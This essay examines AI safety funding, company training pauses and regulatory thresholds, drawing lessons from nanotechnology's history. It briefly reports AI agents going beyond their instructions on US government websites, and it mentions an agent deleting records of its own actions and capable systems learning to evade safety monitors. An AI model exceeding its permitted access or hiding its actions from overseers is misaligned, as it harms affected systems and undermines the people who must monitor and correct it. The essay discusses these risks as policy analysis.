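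OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September after its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had already paused once that summer and shifted resources toward safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

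These pauses drew a lot of political attention, though not always support. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

Both examples are small. OpenAI resumed on October 1, after less than two weeks, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A pause of several years would also be harder on safety staff than these were, because companies pay them out of revenue and investment, and both might dry up if there were no new models to sell.

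### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety outside the AI companies. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its September 2026 post, says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

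The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, covers the other funders. Many of its figures are the compiler's best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna |
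| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
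| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Coefficient provided about three quarters of the 2025 money in this table. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because the two count different grants. Coefficient's share is expected to fall to about 56 percent in 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on one funder, though the three largest funders together would still provide about 90 percent.

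An organization's funding can be more concentrated than its list of backers suggests. The research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But a grant record copied on Longterm Wiki, *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), lists $28.7 million from Coefficient in September 2025. If the record is accurate and the announced total included that grant, Coefficient supplied up to about 95 percent of the money.

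Coefficient Giving is trying to rely less on Moskovitz and Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors that year, more than double the previous year's amount. Those donors provided about a fifth of its 2025 giving to all causes.

Governments fund much less of this research. The Alignment Project, a grants program run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 recipients. That sum is a few percent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, though the institute has other programs. Some of the money is private, from Anthropic, Amazon and Schmidt Sciences.

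AI companies also pay their own safety staff. The companies' safety spending is hard to total, because an engineer who makes a model follow instructions improves both its safety and its sales. At typical salaries, the 100 people Anthropic is moving would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, not counting the computers they use.

The nanotechnology organizations had very little money by comparison. At $1 billion a year, Coefficient commits more in two hours than the Foresight Institute received in its best year from 2010 to 2012. In August 2026, Coefficient committed almost fifteen times as much as the two federally funded society centers received in main grants over eleven years.

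### When the donors' money is in AI

Having several funders protects AI safety groups less if those funders all lose money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. The money that AI safety groups hope for next would also come from AI companies.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." Anthropic has since gone public. The company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's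 Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

The field could survive a crash that only returned funding to its level of a few years earlier. Suppose a funder gives $1 billion a year and holds half its wealth in AI companies. If those companies lost 80 percent of their value and the funder cut its grants in proportion to its losses, it would still give $600 million a year, well above Coefficient's 2025 total. Even if all its wealth were in AI companies, it would give $200 million, more than Coefficient gave in 2024.

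But by then the organizations would have grown to depend on the billion. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand, pay higher salaries and budget more for computing. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million grant over three years. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Multi-year grants would delay layoffs, but a group that triples and then shrinks to its old size may be worse off than one that never grew, because it would still have leases to pay and its best people may leave first.

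Relying on AI money could also make safety researchers less independent. A researcher whose next grant depends on Anthropic's share price might find it harder to recommend anything that would lower it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the charitable movement behind much AI safety funding has grown too close to the companies. Nanotechnology's ethicists had a similar conflict of interest. So far, though, Coefficient's money has also paid for scrutiny that embarrassed OpenAI.

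### Which rules would still apply

The Foresight Guidelines applied to almost no one. By contrast, several rules already apply to existing AI developers, and some of those rules apply regardless of what a model can do.

Company frameworks generally tie safeguards to what a model can do. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the pattern, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to somebody making a biological weapon. It first applied a stricter level in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its newest model had such an ability. Laws mostly base their requirements on the size of the developer or the training run, which is easier to measure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with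 more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk.

| Rule | Trigger | Likely effect of a long slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Company safeguards for existing dangers | Abilities that models already have | Continue, unless the company relaxes them or closes |
| Company safeguards for greater dangers | Abilities that models do not yet have | Dormant |
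| SB 53 and the EU's rules for large models | Computing operations and, in California, revenue | Continue for today's large developers |
| Ordinary liability law | Harm caused by carelessness | Continues |

Rules based on size would hold up best if the slowdown came from a technical limit, because companies could keep training large models even if they gained little from it. The rules would be weaker if investment fell, because companies would train smaller models, and better methods might make some of these as capable as today's while they stayed below the legal thresholds. The revenue test is safer, since a company that earns $10 billion a year could lose 80 percent of that and still earn four times California's threshold.

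The voluntary frameworks are the most likely to lapse, since companies can rewrite them or go bankrupt. NIH was probably right to relax its recombinant DNA rules, and an AI company that has stopped making progress could reasonably claim the same justification after several quiet years, though it would be judging its own products.

Laws can also be weakened, even when public concern is high. In October 2026 somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than no law. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every AI law.

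*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the rest of Amodei's proposals. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access. All of these would be useful even if no better model ever appeared. He also wants a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and legal means of pacing the most advanced work. These would have little effect during a stall but could matter a great deal if progress suddenly resumed.

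A dormant rule can still be useful if somebody remembers it. The 2003 provision for a study of self-replicating machines is still law, but it has had no visible effect for years. An AI threshold would be more likely to stay useful if an agency had to test new models against it every year and publish the results, because the agency's staff would still know how to run the tests when a model crossed the threshold.

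Liability law doesn't need this kind of maintenance, since it already applies to every company. Its weakness, for both AI and replicators, is that no developer could pay for a catastrophe. After a crash, some might be unable to pay for much smaller harms.

All this favors passing laws while politicians are interested. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A slowdown would give legislators time to catch up, but it would also remove their reason to hurry. For now, campaign money gives them one. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that before the November 2026 elections, campaign groups that favor AI safety had become "a major funding force," while a rival group that started with more than $100 million reported no new donations for the quarter.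 Such money can disappear in a single election cycle, but a law stays in force until another majority repeals it.

### Maynard and Dudley's case for broad engagement

Some people who worked on nanotechnology's risks think it sets a good example for AI. In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, two scholars of innovation, argued in The Conversation that nanotechnology did well because its leaders consulted widely. Officials had seen the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared the same would happen to nanotechnology. So they brought in activists, social scientists and other people who knew little about the technology but could see what it might do. Maynard and Dudley say this produced partnerships and international standards that "laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive." They thought AI looked much more closed in 2023, with the White House mostly consulting chief executives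 and the Senate mostly hearing from technical experts.

Maynard had co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knew this work well and was also judging his own part in it.

The record supports part of what they say. Duke's ecologists corrected the engineers' doses of silver, and Vicki Colvin's toxicity research helped chemists make safer particles. In both cases, the outsiders had knowledge the experiment needed, and someone in the laboratory could act on it.

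There is much less evidence that broad engagement made nanotechnology safe or popular. Small size turned out not to be dangerous in itself, so most nanotechnology products might have turned out well anyway. The Santa Barbara center's public discussions had no decision to influence, and few companies volunteered information to the EPA. It is also hard to credit engagement with preventing a backlash, because most people had barely heard of nanotechnology.

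The engagement was also narrower than Maynard and Dudley suggest. They cite the 2003 nanotechnology law as a commitment to hearing from a wide range of people, but Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing from that law. Leaving out Drexler's supporters may have made it easier for everyone else to cooperate.

A narrower form of their advice still makes sense for AI. Hospital staff, bank security teams and people who run power grids know what an unreliable agent could damage, and can help design tests for it. Consultation is more likely to matter now than it was for nanotechnology, because companies and legislators have real decisions to make. But consultation would not replace binding rules, and the nanotechnology record gives little reason to expect it to.

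### Paying for a slow decade

The most obvious preparation is to save. If an organization has a year's spending in reserve and its income falls by 80 percent, it can continue unchanged for 15 months. If it immediately halves its spending, the reserve lasts 40 months, which might be long enough to find new donors. Neither period would have been long enough for an MNT group to outlast a stall that has lasted decades.

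Only an endowment could keep funding AI safety work through a long slowdown. If Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution went into an endowment that paid out 4 percent a year, it would provide $6.4 million annually, more than the Foresight Institute spent even in 2024, its richest year. But that income would support only a small institute, and Coefficient wants a large one. Coefficient thinks money is worth more today than in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan, and because powerful AI may arrive soon. That is a reasonable bet while AI is advancing this fast. A sensible compromise would be to spend most of the money now and endow a few small groups that could rebuild the field later.

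Finding donors outside the AI industry would help more than just finding more donors. Muehlhauser found that the environmental and animal advocacy movements grew mostly through many small funders. Small donors are unlikely to abandon a cause all at once because one industry's shares have fallen. They also kept Foresight running, though for several years on less than $200,000, which would not pay for much AI research. Small donations could support advocacy groups and a modest staff, but experiments on large models would still need rich donors, companies or governments.

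Posts in universities and government agencies last longer than most grants. Some of the nanotechnology society centers' work continued after their grants ended because Arizona State had a permanent school to carry it on. Tenured professors can return to an unfashionable subject without asking a donor. Coefficient has given an initial $10 million toward an institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Many of them will presumably still have careers in mathematics if the money runs out. Agency posts survive a stock market crash, but not necessarily a hostile government.

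High salaries make all of this harder. Coefficient encourages grantees to pay more to compete with AI companies for staff. In a crash, the companies would stop competing, and people who had come to depend on those salaries might be unwilling to take a university post.

### Present problems and the original one

Another common recommendation is to do work that is useful for existing systems. Nanotechnology's toxicologists did this and kept their funding, journals and influence on regulators. AI safety researchers can test whether agents stay within their instructions, build monitors that catch those that don't, and improve the security of the computers the agents run on. Companies would need all of this during a technical stall and at least some of it after a crash.

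But such work can displace the concern that started it. Once federal money was going to nanomaterials, hardly anyone with a secure job was studying replicators or weapons made in nanofactories. Even the Foresight Institute now seeks proposals for AI projects, as in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. So far the displacement has probably done little harm, because nobody has built the machines. If someone found a quick way to build them, few people would be ready.

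AI safety is somewhat better placed, because its present and future problems overlap. Studying silver particles in a wetland doesn't help anyone understand replicators, but an agent that deletes records of its own actions is at least a small example of what people fear from a much stronger one. The overlap is only partial, though. A company may be satisfied with a monitor that catches today's clumsy agents, even though a more capable system could learn to avoid it. Funders can guard against this by asking, before funding a project, whether its result should still hold for a far more capable system that is trying to defeat it.

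Funders can also keep some money for work that nobody needs yet. Coefficient already has one team planning for powerful AI within a few years, while its other teams prepare for a range of dates. In a slow period, it would need a small group preparing for a sudden restart. An AI stall could be much shorter than nanotechnology's, because the chips, data and trained engineers would still exist, and one better training method might be enough to restart progress.

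Many people in AI safety would welcome a slowdown despite the lost income. One of Chen's commenters suggested that a fall in funding might be fine, "because funding is worth much less in that world." If powerful AI is further away, the work is less urgent and there is more time to do it. More money also can't speed up some research, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Coefficient reports that staff time is already its main constraint.

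If powerful AI were three years away and safety research received $1 billion a year, the research would get $3 billion in total. If funding crashed to $200 million a year, reaching that total would take 15 years, so the slowdown would have to delay powerful AI by at least 12 years to make up for the crash. This probably overstates the delay required, since researchers tend to spend the first $200 million on their best ideas and slow research can build on earlier results. But the estimate also assumes that the research continues. A deliberate pause is the best kind of slowdown for this, because it can add time while keeping the staff in place, and Anthropic has used its own short delay to move people toward alignment. A stall would add unplanned time, when most of the people who might have used it could be looking for other work.
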